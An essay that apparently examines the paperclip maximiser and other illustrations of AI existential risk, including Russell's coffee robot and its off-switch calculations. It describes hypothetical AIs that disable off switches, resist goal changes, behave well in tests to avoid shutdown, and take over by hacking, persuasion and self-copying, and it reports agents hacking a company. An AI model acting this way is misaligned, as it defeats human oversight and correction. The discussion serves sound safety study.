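Pinker made this argument more fully in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). Western societies once tolerated appalling rates of death and injury in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to improve regulations and designs, and fatality rates fell by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the early twentieth century. He accuses those who warn about AI of writing as if none of this had happened.

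This objection is better than the one about misunderstanding, because it concerns what people will do and Pinker can cite a real safety record. But that record depends on learning from accidents. Engineers can study a crashed aeroplane and change the next one. If an accident with a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it. Testing beforehand would help only if the machine behaved the same way in the test as it would afterwards, and a machine that understood its situation might behave well in the test to avoid being switched off. Pinker could reply that engineers will first meet smaller failures in weaker machines and learn from those. Whether the small failures will resemble the large one is a serious question, but the paperclip story doesn't help answer it, since it skips straight from the mistake to the catastrophe.

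Some of Pinker's evidence is also out of date. In 2018 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build an AI with general intelligence. In September 2026, according to O'Connell, Coxon resigned in protest against Anthropic's irresponsible approach to building superintelligent AI.

### Planning permission for a paperclip planet

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, disputes a different part of the story. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary from September 2026 that first appeared in The Conversation, he ranks five ways in which AI might destroy us and puts the paperclip scenario second least likely. He accepts that a superintelligent AI might be indifferent to human survival, but he objects that the scenario "confuses intelligence with power".

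Walsh points out that a machine that wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission. Even if it got permission, interest groups would go to court and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. He compares the paperclip factories to data centres, which people increasingly oppose. Pinker had similarly argued that an AI without human cooperation would be an "impotent brain in a vat". He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined a superintelligence designing a faster chip in an instant but then needing a factory, a power supply and materials from all over the world to make it.

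This objection doesn't dispute the story's lesson about goals. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, separates two of the book's premises. One is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and the other is that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect. The paperclip story illustrates how a machine could want such a thing. Walsh rejects the first premise, so he could accept everything the story teaches about indifference and still not be worried.

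A speaker can't dismiss a skeptical listener as having missed the point. The story includes the machine's conquest of the planet but gives no argument for it, so the audience can fairly ask how the machine does it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) try to answer that question in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the objection as a series of checkpoints at which people could intervene. According to the objection, a superintelligence could threaten us only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, let it reach dangerous weapons and failed to turn it off.

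Swoboda and colleagues think that once someone has built the machine, the remaining checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into computer networks and copy itself to many places. They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but point out that people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

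Their answer depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. If the machine is better than humans at persuasion and planning as well as science, much of its power follows. Walsh's obstacles would hinder a machine more if it were brilliant at science but poor at politics. But his own article describes a way around them. He reports that researchers at Stanford University used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory and received the viruses in test tubes, for a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. None of this needed planning permission. Walsh argues that killing everyone with a virus would still be very hard, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. This biological objection is stronger than his point that the paperclip factories would need a permit.

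Data centres are an awkward comparison for Walsh as well. People protest against them, but companies build them because they expect to make money. If a machine made its owners rich, people would defend it in planning disputes and in court, at least for as long as it needed their help.

### Is the denial the mistake?

Many people who explain AI risk try to avoid sounding absurd by saying they do not mean *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which an AI called Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity. The pseudonymous writer skluug, who admits having no relevant expertise, thinks they should instead say that the film's threat is real, apart from the time travel.

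In the Terminator films, skluug found no sign that Skynet hates humanity. In the first, Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second, it fights back when people panic and try to pull the plug. An AI that attacks people because they might turn it off is an example of instrumental convergence, which the paperclip maximiser also illustrates. Yet people who deny that AI risk resembles the films usually say that real AI would not hate us. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that the field had suffered from stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

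On skluug's view, denying the resemblance is dishonest if the speaker does it only to seem respectable. It can also backfire, because an audience that hears "it's nothing like *The Terminator*" and then a description of machines killing everyone will wonder what it has misunderstood. Films can also build support for dealing with a real danger. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* attracted a lot of attention at about the time that work on asteroids was gaining political support.

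This argument has a lot of merit, and it deals with absurdity more directly than a search for a better example does. skluug argues that people find the film silly largely because machines exterminate humanity in it, and that a speaker who believes this could happen can't avoid the silliness by changing the machine's goal. Pinker's article supports the point. He mocks both evil robots and the paperclip scenarios, which he says worriers turned to once the robots had become "too kitschy to take seriously".

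But skluug's evidence about hatred comes from the script, and communicators have to deal with what audiences remember. Piper, a well-informed journalist, remembered loathing that isn't in the script, and other viewers may well do the same after watching robots kill people for two hours. The film also shows humans putting up a fairly even fight, as skluug concedes, and its AI turns on people because they threaten it, so it does little to illustrate harm from indifference, which the paperclip story makes clearer. A speaker could use Skynet to explain why a machine might resist shutdown, and say plainly that it needn't be angry.

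Communicators also disagree about whether to sound normal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) praises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for making AI risk sound ordinary in his book *Human Compatible*. Russell starts from familiar subjects such as Facebook and self-driving cars, and mentions the weird scenarios without dwelling on them. The reviewer jokes that if aliens landed on the White House lawn, Russell could report it so that people found it interesting and then turned to the sports page. But a campaigner who wants readers to demand a new law may not want them to move on so calmly.

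Yudkowsky and Soares made the opposite choice in their book. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. The reviewer contrasts the institute with incrementalists, who prefer a moderate approach that keeps academics, companies and governments willing to talk. Both could be right about different audiences, since a blunt warning might persuade voters but put off civil servants.

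### How many people react this way?

Kaufman, the newcomer and O'Connell describe their own reactions reliably, but their accounts are poor evidence of how other people react. Kaufman was talking to people who already doubted the risk, and O'Connell had spent months among people who feared it. The newcomer was interested enough to keep reading and to write a long post, while most people who lose interest in a subject never mention it again. Anyone the paperclip story persuaded also has little reason to write a complaint about it.

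The newcomer rated the account of their own experience as certain and had "very high" confidence that an average person would react in the same way. The post's only support for the second rating is the thought that less interested people would be harder to persuade. One reader replied that, in their limited experience, few people working on AI safety used such arguments in outreach anyway.

The testimonies show that the example puts some listeners off, but not whether that is one listener in a hundred or most of them, or how many would have kept listening if the example had been *The Terminator*. An experiment could measure this, though nobody seems to have run one. Researchers would tell the paperclip story to a random half of an audience and a different story to the rest, then ask both groups what they understood and whether they wanted to hear more.

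## What do people take the example to mean?

Two people can accept everything in the paperclip story and still disagree about what anyone should do, because listeners have to work out for themselves how the machine came to have the goal of making paperclips. They might explain this in any of three ways, each of which suggests a different remedy.

| Reading | How the machine comes to want paperclips | What a listener concludes should be done |
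|---|---|---|
| Foolish order | A factory tells a literal-minded AI to make as many as it can | Word the order better |
| Badly specified goal | Designers want something sensible, but the goal they write down doesn't capture it | Write better goals, and test them before relying on the machine |
| Goal nobody chose | Designers aim for something sensible, but training produces a machine that wants something else | Learn to control or check what training produces, and don't build very capable machines until someone can |

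A speaker can find out which reading an audience has picked up by asking whether a better instruction would have prevented the disaster. If the problem was a careless request, the factory manager could have asked for a thousand boxes by Friday, and probably nothing terrible would have happened. If the problem was a badly specified goal, the designers could have prevented the disaster by writing down precisely what they wanted, though perhaps nobody knows how to do that. But if training produced a goal that nobody chose, the disaster would have happened anyway, because the machine was never pursuing what people told it to.

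The most comforting reading is that a person gave the AI a foolish order, since this suggests that better management could prevent the end of the world. Both paperclip explainers from September 2026 told the story this way. A legislator who believed it might require companies to check every command before an AI carries it out, but that law would do little about a machine with a goal of its own.

### What Yudkowsky says he meant

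Yudkowsky has objected to the popular version of the example at least twice on Twitter. In December 2018 he wrote that the original idea was an "utter alignment failure", which leaves a superintelligence with a goal that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". In his account, no one owns a factory or has any use for paperclips. The superintelligence gets the most value per gram from tiny molecular structures that happen to look like paperclips.

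He returned to the subject on 27 October 2022, and in the conversation that followed he wrote "this is exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about". He called the related lesson "false and not valuable". His comments bewildered the reader who posted *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* online to ask for help, and who couldn't see what was wrong with the example. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the confusion, because the reader had met the example, or one like it, in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in Rob Miles's videos about a stamp-collecting machine and on the blog Wait But Why.

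Yudkowsky has also contrasted the popular reading of the example with the one he intended. In the popular reading, the first human-level AI might appear in a paperclip factory. It does what people had in mind, "but too much of it", because AIs carry out orders mechanically. Yudkowsky meant that handing the future to an arbitrary superintelligence is dangerous, because the world that best meets its goals may be almost worthless to us, even if we are broad-minded about what has value.

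Someone who replied to the post asked why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to complain. He had already complained in 2018, but by then the example was fifteen years old and other people had been telling their own versions of it.

He is right that better wording would not help against a machine that ignores what people say. But "not valuable" is too harsh if it covers every story about a badly chosen goal. One reply to *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* defended the related lesson that you have to be "insanely precise" if an AI is going to do exactly what you say. Any gap between the words and the intention becomes dangerous when a very capable machine pursues the words as hard as it can. Designers do choose bad measures, and a speaker can honestly use the paperclip example to warn about that, but telling it this way will not warn anyone about goals that arise in training.

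Another commenter argued that a paperclip maximiser is dangerous because its primary goals do not include never harming anyone, obeying humans or shutting down when told to. Its makers have in effect designed it without an off switch, and this would be true whatever it made. A listener who agrees will want designers to add the missing goals. That is sensible advice if the machine reliably adopts the goals its designers give it, but this fails when training produces a goal nobody chose.

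### What the early texts support

Yudkowsky later explained what he meant by the example, but Bostrom's 2003 paper is also evidence of its meaning. In it, Bostrom blames well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing the goal system. The idea of a badly specified goal has therefore been in print for as long as the paperclip story, so people who understand the example that way are not misreading it.

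Bostrom's version is still an odd example of a badly specified goal. Such a goal usually resembles what the designers wanted, as smiles resemble happiness, but he named no sensible goal that a team could have misspecified as making paperclips. His programmers make a design mistake, yet the outcome looks as random as the one Yudkowsky describes, so a reader could reasonably come away with either account. The reading in which someone foolishly orders an AI to make paperclips has much less support, since nobody in Bostrom's paper asks for them.

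Yudkowsky's mailing-list message of March 2003 doesn't settle the matter either. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would lack the humanlike qualities under discussion and would have only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us because we judge it with "our full moral architectures". He was illustrating how alien a machine's motives could be. In that passage he didn't mention molecules or how the machine got its goal.

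He remembers an earlier message that did describe tiny molecules shaped like paperclips, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody seems to have found it. The surviving message fits his claim that the goal was meant to be arbitrary but doesn't confirm that he was thinking of a failure in training.

### John, Mary and the Eiffel Tower

A retelling on LessWrong suggests how the story came to include a foolish order if neither man wrote about one. Its writer gives the popular version, in which a man called John builds a superintelligent AI called Mary, and then explains what is wrong with that version. The table follows the popular version sentence by sentence.

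| What happens | What a listener may infer | How the writer's correction changes it |
|---|---|---|
| John creates a superintelligent AI and names it Mary | The machine is a sort of employee | No change |
| John asks Mary for some paperclips | The trouble begins with a request | Mary may ignore requests altogether |
| He tells her to get as many as she can | He should have given a number | He asks for ten and still gets mountains of them |
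| She takes him literally and empties his bank account to buy millions | She is obedient but doesn't understand him | She may not care what he meant |
| Even millions are fewer than she could get | The words of the order drive everything | Her own liking for paperclips drives it |
| She trades Bitcoin to make more money | Money is useful for her task | No change |
| She opens paperclip factories | This is a business that has got out of hand | No change |
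| She turns cars, buildings and the Eiffel Tower into more paperclips than anyone could want | She is giving John what he wanted, but too much of it | He asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, and she makes paperclips |
| She kills everyone with a bioweapon so that nobody can turn her off | She kills in order to finish John's task | She would still have a reason to kill, but the task is hers |
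| She converts the world and the stars, still following John's badly specified command | The command was to blame | More precise wording would not have saved anyone |

Most of these sentences would appear in any lively version of the story. A storyteller needs someone to start the action, and a man asking for paperclips is an easy choice. But once John has asked, everything Mary does looks like a response to him. The writer complains that this makes her sound like an evil genie, who might have done exactly what John wanted if he had been more careful.

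The sentences about raising money and preventing shutdown need little or no correction. They illustrate instrumental convergence, and a listener who wrongly blames John can still learn it from them. The misreading mainly affects what the listener thinks caused the disaster, and therefore what they think would prevent it.

The writer explains the correction by comparing an instruction to a coded message. John can fail to put what he wants into the message, which is outer misalignment, or Mary can fail to act on it properly, which the writer calls inner misalignment. This is easy to remember, but the second half covers two different problems, since Mary might misunderstand John or might understand him and not care. Explaining the instruction again might help with the first problem but would not help with the second. The comparison also focuses on John's message, although in the writer's alternative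 account Mary's goal comes from a quirk of her design and training data.

The correction also creates a new problem. The writer warns that a real AI might just laugh at our laws and shoot us in the head. Laughter suggests contempt, and the paperclip example is useful partly because its machine has none. The writer ends by claiming that nobody yet knows how to ask for even ten paperclips without causing a massacre, however carefully they word the request. This claim goes well beyond the argument, which shows only that a machine might ignore its instructions, not that every superintelligence would.

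### A new name

LessWrong tried to correct the misunderstanding by renaming the example. By April 2023 its wiki called the machine a "squiggle maximizer", where a squiggle is a tiny molecular shape of no use to anybody. The wiki's revision history, which lists Raymond Arnold among the editors, shows the change from a machine that maximized paperclips to one that maximized "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". A new note said that many people had thought the example was about an AI instructed to manufacture paperclips, but it gave no figure.

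The note first stated as fact that the original lesson was about inner misalignment. A later edit attributed this claim to Yudkowsky, saying he "has since stated" it. This is more accurate because the early texts give little evidence of what he intended.

One advantage of the new name is that nobody would ask for squiggles, so listeners can't imagine a careless factory manager giving the order and have to ask where the goal came from. Paperclips also have an unhelpful association. Members of LessWrong often call the machine Clippy, after the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, and anyone who remembers that assistant's unwanted help may already be thinking of software that misunderstands its user.

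But a newcomer doesn't know what a squiggle is, and a speaker could explain the paperclips properly in the time it takes to explain squiggles. Even the wiki's editors found the change awkward. After one edit, the entry described a machine whose goal was to have as many molecular squiggles as possible, but in the next sentence the machine was still earning money to buy paperclips.

Some LessWrong readers objected to the change. One argued that the paperclip maximiser and the squiggle maximiser had become different ideas despite their shared origin. Another thought the paperclip version was a good story for beginners, even though nobody expects exactly that to happen. To this reader, the squiggle version looked like a theory of what an AI would do after killing everyone, and they had seen no argument that squiggles were more likely than anything else. Newspapers were still writing about paperclips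 in September 2026.

### Metaphor or forecast?

A listener who hears that AI might turn us into paperclips can fairly ask whether anyone expects this. Hardly anyone does, and according to the wiki, paperclips were a good choice partly because nobody is likely to build an AI that makes them that way. The answer is less clear for squiggles, because some people have tried to show that a superintelligence would end up wanting something like them.

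An essay from 2024 sets out one such argument, which it presents as a version of Yudkowsky's view:

1. Intelligence involves finding patterns, which lets a mind store what it knows in a simpler form. As AIs become more intelligent, they will therefore represent things, including their goals, more simply.
2. The simplest goals add up the value of many small, separate parts and apply everywhere. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" is more complicated than it sounds, because someone has to define a room.
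3. The goals of very intelligent AIs will therefore drift towards filling the universe with some small pattern.

According to the essay, training that rewards better behavior might not prevent this drift, because an AI that understands its situation could behave well to win people's trust, whatever its goal. Its behavior would then depend very little on its goal, so the goal could become simpler without anyone noticing.

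The essay compares such an AI to an extreme kind of utilitarian, a person who thinks only pleasure matters and would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most of it. The comparison makes the idea less strange, because some intelligent people hold a view like that, but it doesn't show that AIs will. The essay calls arguments about which goals are simple "inherently very vague and speculative" and doesn't claim to endorse the conclusion.

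In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said it was unimportant that the squiggles were small and simple, and that the machine might build giant mechanical clocks instead. His argument depends on the product being worthless even to someone with very generous ideas about value.

He did have a reason for guessing that the objects would be small. Suppose a machine scores one point for each object, has *M* grams of matter, and needs *c* grams for each. Its score is

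*M* / *c*

so it does best by making *c* as small as it can while the object still counts. He compared this to buying cookies that cost a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars. The reasoning works only if the machine counts objects, and a machine that cared about the size or variety of its clocks would behave differently.

Someone then asked Yudkowsky for rough odds that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles. He answered "maybe 1:3 against", or about one chance in four, and said he had never considered the question before that day. He added that the estimate didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction.

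With that margin, the true odds could be as low as 1 to 300, or about 0.3 percent, or as high as 100 to 3, or about 97 percent. An estimate with a range that wide is barely a forecast. It is also conditional on an uncontrolled superintelligence already existing, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a one-in-four chance that AI will turn us into squiggles.

Yudkowsky also thought it possible that an AI's goals would be far more complicated than ours. Training might give it new preferences much faster than evolution gave them to us, and many of those might survive when the AI reflected on what it wanted. He thought the AI was much less likely to keep these preferences than to acquire them. Such an AI would look nothing like a paperclip maximiser, but people could fare just as badly under it.

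The paperclips are a metaphor, the squiggles are a loose guess, and the forecast is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably want something we would find worthless. A speaker who doesn't separate these may lead the audience to reject the forecast because a literal paperclip maximiser is unlikely. A commenter on *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* wrote that nobody will build a paperclip maximiser, and worried that people who rightly dismiss it may become too confident that AI is safe.

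### More examples, or a better plot

Speakers can also prevent the misunderstanding by using several examples. One commenter, frustrated at hearing about paperclips every time, thought people would have understood Yudkowsky better if speakers had found many different ways to make his point. Every example has some misleading details, but a listener who hears several can discard the details that change and keep what the examples have in common.

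This works only if the misleading details change from one story to the next. If a speaker follows the paperclip story with one about a machine told to collect stamps, the audience will be even more certain that the instruction was the problem. The stories need to differ in how the machine gets its goal. A speaker could combine the paperclip story with the AI that rearranges faces to produce smiles and the robot that learns to run to the right instead of to the coin. The smile AI's designers chose a bad measure, while the robot learned a different goal even though its designers chose a good one.

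Giving several examples also takes longer than giving one, which matters on the radio, and may not make the warning more convincing. Kaufman had collected at least five examples and thought they were all a bit silly.

A speaker with time for only one story can add a few seconds of explanation, such as "nobody asked it for paperclips", to rule out the idea that someone gave the AI a foolish order. But people who retell a story often leave out the explanation or attach a different one, as the Associated Press did with Bostrom's remark about a false utopia.

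Building the explanation into the plot is safer. A company tries to make an AI that helps people, but training leaves it with a goal as pointless to us as making paperclips, and it is clever enough to achieve it. Anyone who repeats this version has to mention that the company wanted something else. It is less funny than the John and Mary version, and the audience will immediately ask how training could go so wrong. A speaker who can't answer will struggle, but the question is at least about the machine rather than John's choice of words.

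## Do King Midas and the coffee-fetching robot explain the danger better?

Speakers can avoid having to explain that nobody ordered the paperclips by telling a different story. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, often uses the myth of King Midas and a story about a robot that fetches coffee. Both are easier to follow than the paperclip story, but each leaves out part of the argument.

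### Wishes granted too literally

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used several old tales to warn about machines long before the paperclip example appeared. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote about programs that could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He noted that the magic in many tales is "literal-minded", so people get what they said and not what they wanted.

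In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and he is close to drowning when the master returns. Wiener was interested in the timing, because the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom. Similarly, someone whose machine works faster than people can follow may not know when to turn it off until it is too late.

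Wiener also described a bottle factory, 43 years before Bostrom's very similar example. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because by the time he learns he should have stopped, he has six months' worth of bottles that nobody will buy. As in the paperclip story, a machine makes far too many of a dull object and nobody intends any harm. But the factory doesn't plan ahead, so it ruins only its owner.

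In W. W. Jacobs's short story "The Monkey's Paw", a man asks a magic paw for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father gets exactly the sum he asked for, so a speaker can use the story to show that even a modest goal can do terrible harm, depending on how it is achieved. But the harm is deliberate, because a holy man put the spell on the paw to teach people not to interfere with fate. A speaker who wants to explain danger without malice has to leave out the holy man.

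Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell (2017) quoted this in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* and said that it could equally have come from King Midas. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. His food, drink and relatives all did, and in Russell's telling he died of starvation. Russell calls the mistake of stating an objective that doesn't match what we want "the King Midas problem".

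Toby Walsh, who objected that a paperclip planet would need planning permission, has adopted the term "King Midas problem". Walsh and Osborne (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, a Live Science extract from Walsh's book *God AI* dated December 2026, present it as the risk that a poorly thought-out prompt leads an advanced AI to do something disastrous. Walsh uses paperclips to explain why a machine might not care what happens to people. In *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco*, a report on his September article, the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice says he calls paperclips the classic example of indifference.

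### What Midas gains and loses

Most adults already know the story of Midas, and Russell told it in about half a minute. Midas's wish for gold is also easy to understand, whereas a listener may ask why anybody would build a machine to fill space with paperclips. Because the story is a myth, the audience accepts the magic and doesn't suspect the speaker of predicting it.

The King Midas story is familiar, but many people learned it as a warning about greed. They may conclude that AI is dangerous in the hands of people who want too much, such as company bosses, and that someone with modest wishes has nothing to fear. The danger doesn't depend on greed, though. The programmers in Bostrom's story meant well, and the father in "The Monkey's Paw" wanted only £200.

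In Ovid's version of the Midas myth, which is the best known, the god who granted the wish also lets Midas wash it away in a river. Russell's unhappy ending suits a talk about catastrophe better, but listeners who remember the river will think of a mistake that someone can undo. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has the same problem, since the broom has no will of its own and people do bring it back under control, according to a text on Aberystwyth University's website. Yudkowsky dealt with this by changing the ending. At a New York University conference, he compared a runaway AI to the broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that multiplies and becomes more efficient after Mickey Mouse enchants it, but said that no sorcerer would arrive to stop the AI (Conn, 2016, *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*).

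The Midas story's largest gap is that it contains no machine. The golden touch is a power, not an agent, so it can't make plans, gather resources, or stop Midas from begging the god to take it back. The story therefore illustrates a badly chosen goal but doesn't explain why correcting the goal would be difficult.

The Midas story also encourages the idea that better wording would solve the problem, perhaps even more than the paperclip story does, since Midas did make a foolish request. Russell answers this in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) by imagining a robot that hears the king's wish and replies, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" It then suggests that the king point at particular objects and say a magic word. The robot treats the king's words as evidence of what he wants instead of simply obeying them. Told this way, the story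 is about building a machine that checks what the king wants, so he doesn't have to word his wish more carefully.

An example without magic could avoid some of these difficulties. In *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, McDonald worries that newcomers will hear the paperclip story as a tale of a machine "turning evil". He suggests starting with the rooks at the Puy du Fou theme park in France. Staff taught six of them to drop litter into a box that gave them a treat each time, and some tried dropping in pieces of wood instead. Nobody thinks the rooks were wicked or expects them to share our idea of litter.

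The rooks are a real example and illustrate a proxy goal well. But the worst they can do is eat too many treats, and their trainers can take the box away. McDonald offers them as preparation for the paperclip story, not as a replacement.

### The robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead

After telling the TED audience about Midas, Russell said that putting in the wrong objective was only part of the problem. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch the coffee. The robot considers how it might fail and realises that someone might switch it off. It disables its off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which was the one thing Russell asked the audience to remember from his talk. The robot might also taser the other customers in Starbucks, in case they interfere.

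The coffee-fetching robot illustrates instrumental convergence in its simplest form, and fetching coffee is a sensible thing to ask of a machine, unlike making endless paperclips.

The reasoning is easy to check with numbers. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. It has a 95 percent chance of succeeding if it stays on, and a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off first. Its expected score is the average it would get if it faced the same choice many times.

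| Robot's choice | Chance of staying on | Chance of success if on | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Disable the switch | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Disabling the switch raises the score by 0.095, so a robot built only to maximize its score will do it. If the chance of someone switching it off were one in a million, the gain would be tiny, but the robot would still disable the switch because its score includes no penalty for doing so.

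Designers could change that with a single number, a penalty subtracted whenever the robot disables its switch. Any penalty above 0.095 would make the robot leave the switch alone and let people turn it off. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, disabling the switch is worth 0.85, slightly less than the 0.855 for leaving it alone.

### "Why would we be so stupid?"

In 2019, some of the best-known researchers in AI argued online about whether it is that easy. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an article saying that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it, and Russell replied with the coffee robot. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

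Russell made a narrow claim about a simple mathematical model in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best solution then includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch the agent off. Russell said that nobody could rebut this, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

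LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He thought it would matter only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five reasons for thinking that people could prevent the danger:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
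2. Designers would include safeguards in the objective of any very powerful machine.
3. They would also include a way to add new safeguards when the machine did something they had not foreseen.
4. Even a superintelligent machine has a body that people can attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. People could build a second machine just to neutralise the first, and with similar computing power the specialist would always win.

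LeCun later compared Russell's argument to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

The penalty in the coffee calculation is a brake of this kind, and for a single cup it works well. The robot can never gain more than 0.95 by disabling its switch, so a penalty of 1 is enough however likely its owner is to switch it off. A smaller penalty would fail when people were most determined to stop the robot. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot leaves the switch alone when the risk of shutdown is 10 percent, but at 11 percent it disables the switch because it gains 0.1045 by doing so.

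It is harder to set a penalty for a larger goal. If *q* is the chance that someone switches the robot off, *s* its chance of success if it stays on, and *V* the value of the task, the robot gains

*q* × *s* × *V*

by disabling the switch. A task worth a thousand cups would need a penalty of more than 95 at the original odds, and a machine that wants as much coffee as possible has no highest value of *V* from which to calculate a safe penalty.

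A huge penalty for disabling the switch could instead stop the robot from fetching coffee at all. Suppose the penalty is a million cups, and the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the switch by accident whenever it goes through a door. Each trip then carries an average penalty of one cup, which is more than the trip is worth, so the robot never leaves the cupboard. The designers could exempt accidents from the penalty, but then they would have to define an accident.

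They would also have to define "disabling". Zador unintentionally showed why this is difficult when he objected that a very powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that one of the things he was trying to avoid was a robot that could stop anyone from ever switching it off. A penalty for cutting the wire would not apply to the force field, or to a robot that locked the door or persuaded its owner that everything was fine.

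The comparison with brakes fails here because a car doesn't look for ways to keep moving that its engineers forgot to rule out. Richard Mallah, who joined the discussion on Russell's side, said there were too many caveats to list and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

LeCun's third reason, that machines would be easier to correct than people because we can modify their firmware, holds only while the machine allows the change. The coffee robot would resist a change of goal for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would. A 2019 feature in the Church Times quotes the researcher Steve Omohundro, who compared such a change to an arsonist making an agent that loves books enjoy burning them.

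Zador's better objection was that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the coffee example, if disabling the switch carries more than a 10 percent chance that people stop the robot anyway, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. Russell answered that in his model the button was the best choice by definition, and that Zador had changed the model. He was right, but audiences want to know about the real world, where people can fight back. But Zador's objection is weaker for more capable machines, because they would be better at avoiding retaliation.

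Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with our values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, giving the examples of social media companies that had maximised clicks and fossil fuel companies that maximise profit. LeCun thought such cases supported his view, since people notice bad effects and correct them. Early jetliners lost wings, he said, and early cars had no seat belts. He accepted that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective and that people must be able to update it, but he thought that an existential threat would have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it.

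Yoshua Bengio, trying to summarise the dispute, suggested that it was partly about how much risk to accept. A 99.9 percent chance that people can solve the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about how worried to be.

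LeCun also said that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, so discussing how to control autonomous systems was like arguing about the sex of angels. His argument is much less reassuring after OpenAI's agents hacked into another company in the summer of 2026.

The coffee robot did not persuade the experts who doubted the risk. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, by the researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), calls the exchange between Russell and LeCun confused and suggests that it might disorient a newcomer. In his view, both sides should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given what we know about the world and the goals a machine might have. Russell's example proves that it is the best strategy for some machines, and LeCun's examples of safeguards show that this isn't true of all machines, but neither man estimated which kind people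 were likely to build.

The coffee robot example led to a more useful debate than paperclips usually do. Participants argued about whether safeguards would work, which a legislator considering a compulsory kill switch also needs to know. None of them complained that fetching coffee was a silly goal.

### A robot that isn't sure what you want

Russell and three colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't rely on a penalty. This makes the coffee robot unusual among illustrations of AI risk, most of which end with the disaster. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

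Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its plan would help the human, which is worth 1, and a 40 percent chance that it would do harm, which is worth −1. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always makes the right decision, the robot's choices look like this:

| Robot's choice | Expected value to the human |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
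| Announce the plan and wait | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

The robot does best by waiting, because the human will stop it only if the plan is bad, which keeps the robot from doing harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks its plan might be good or bad.

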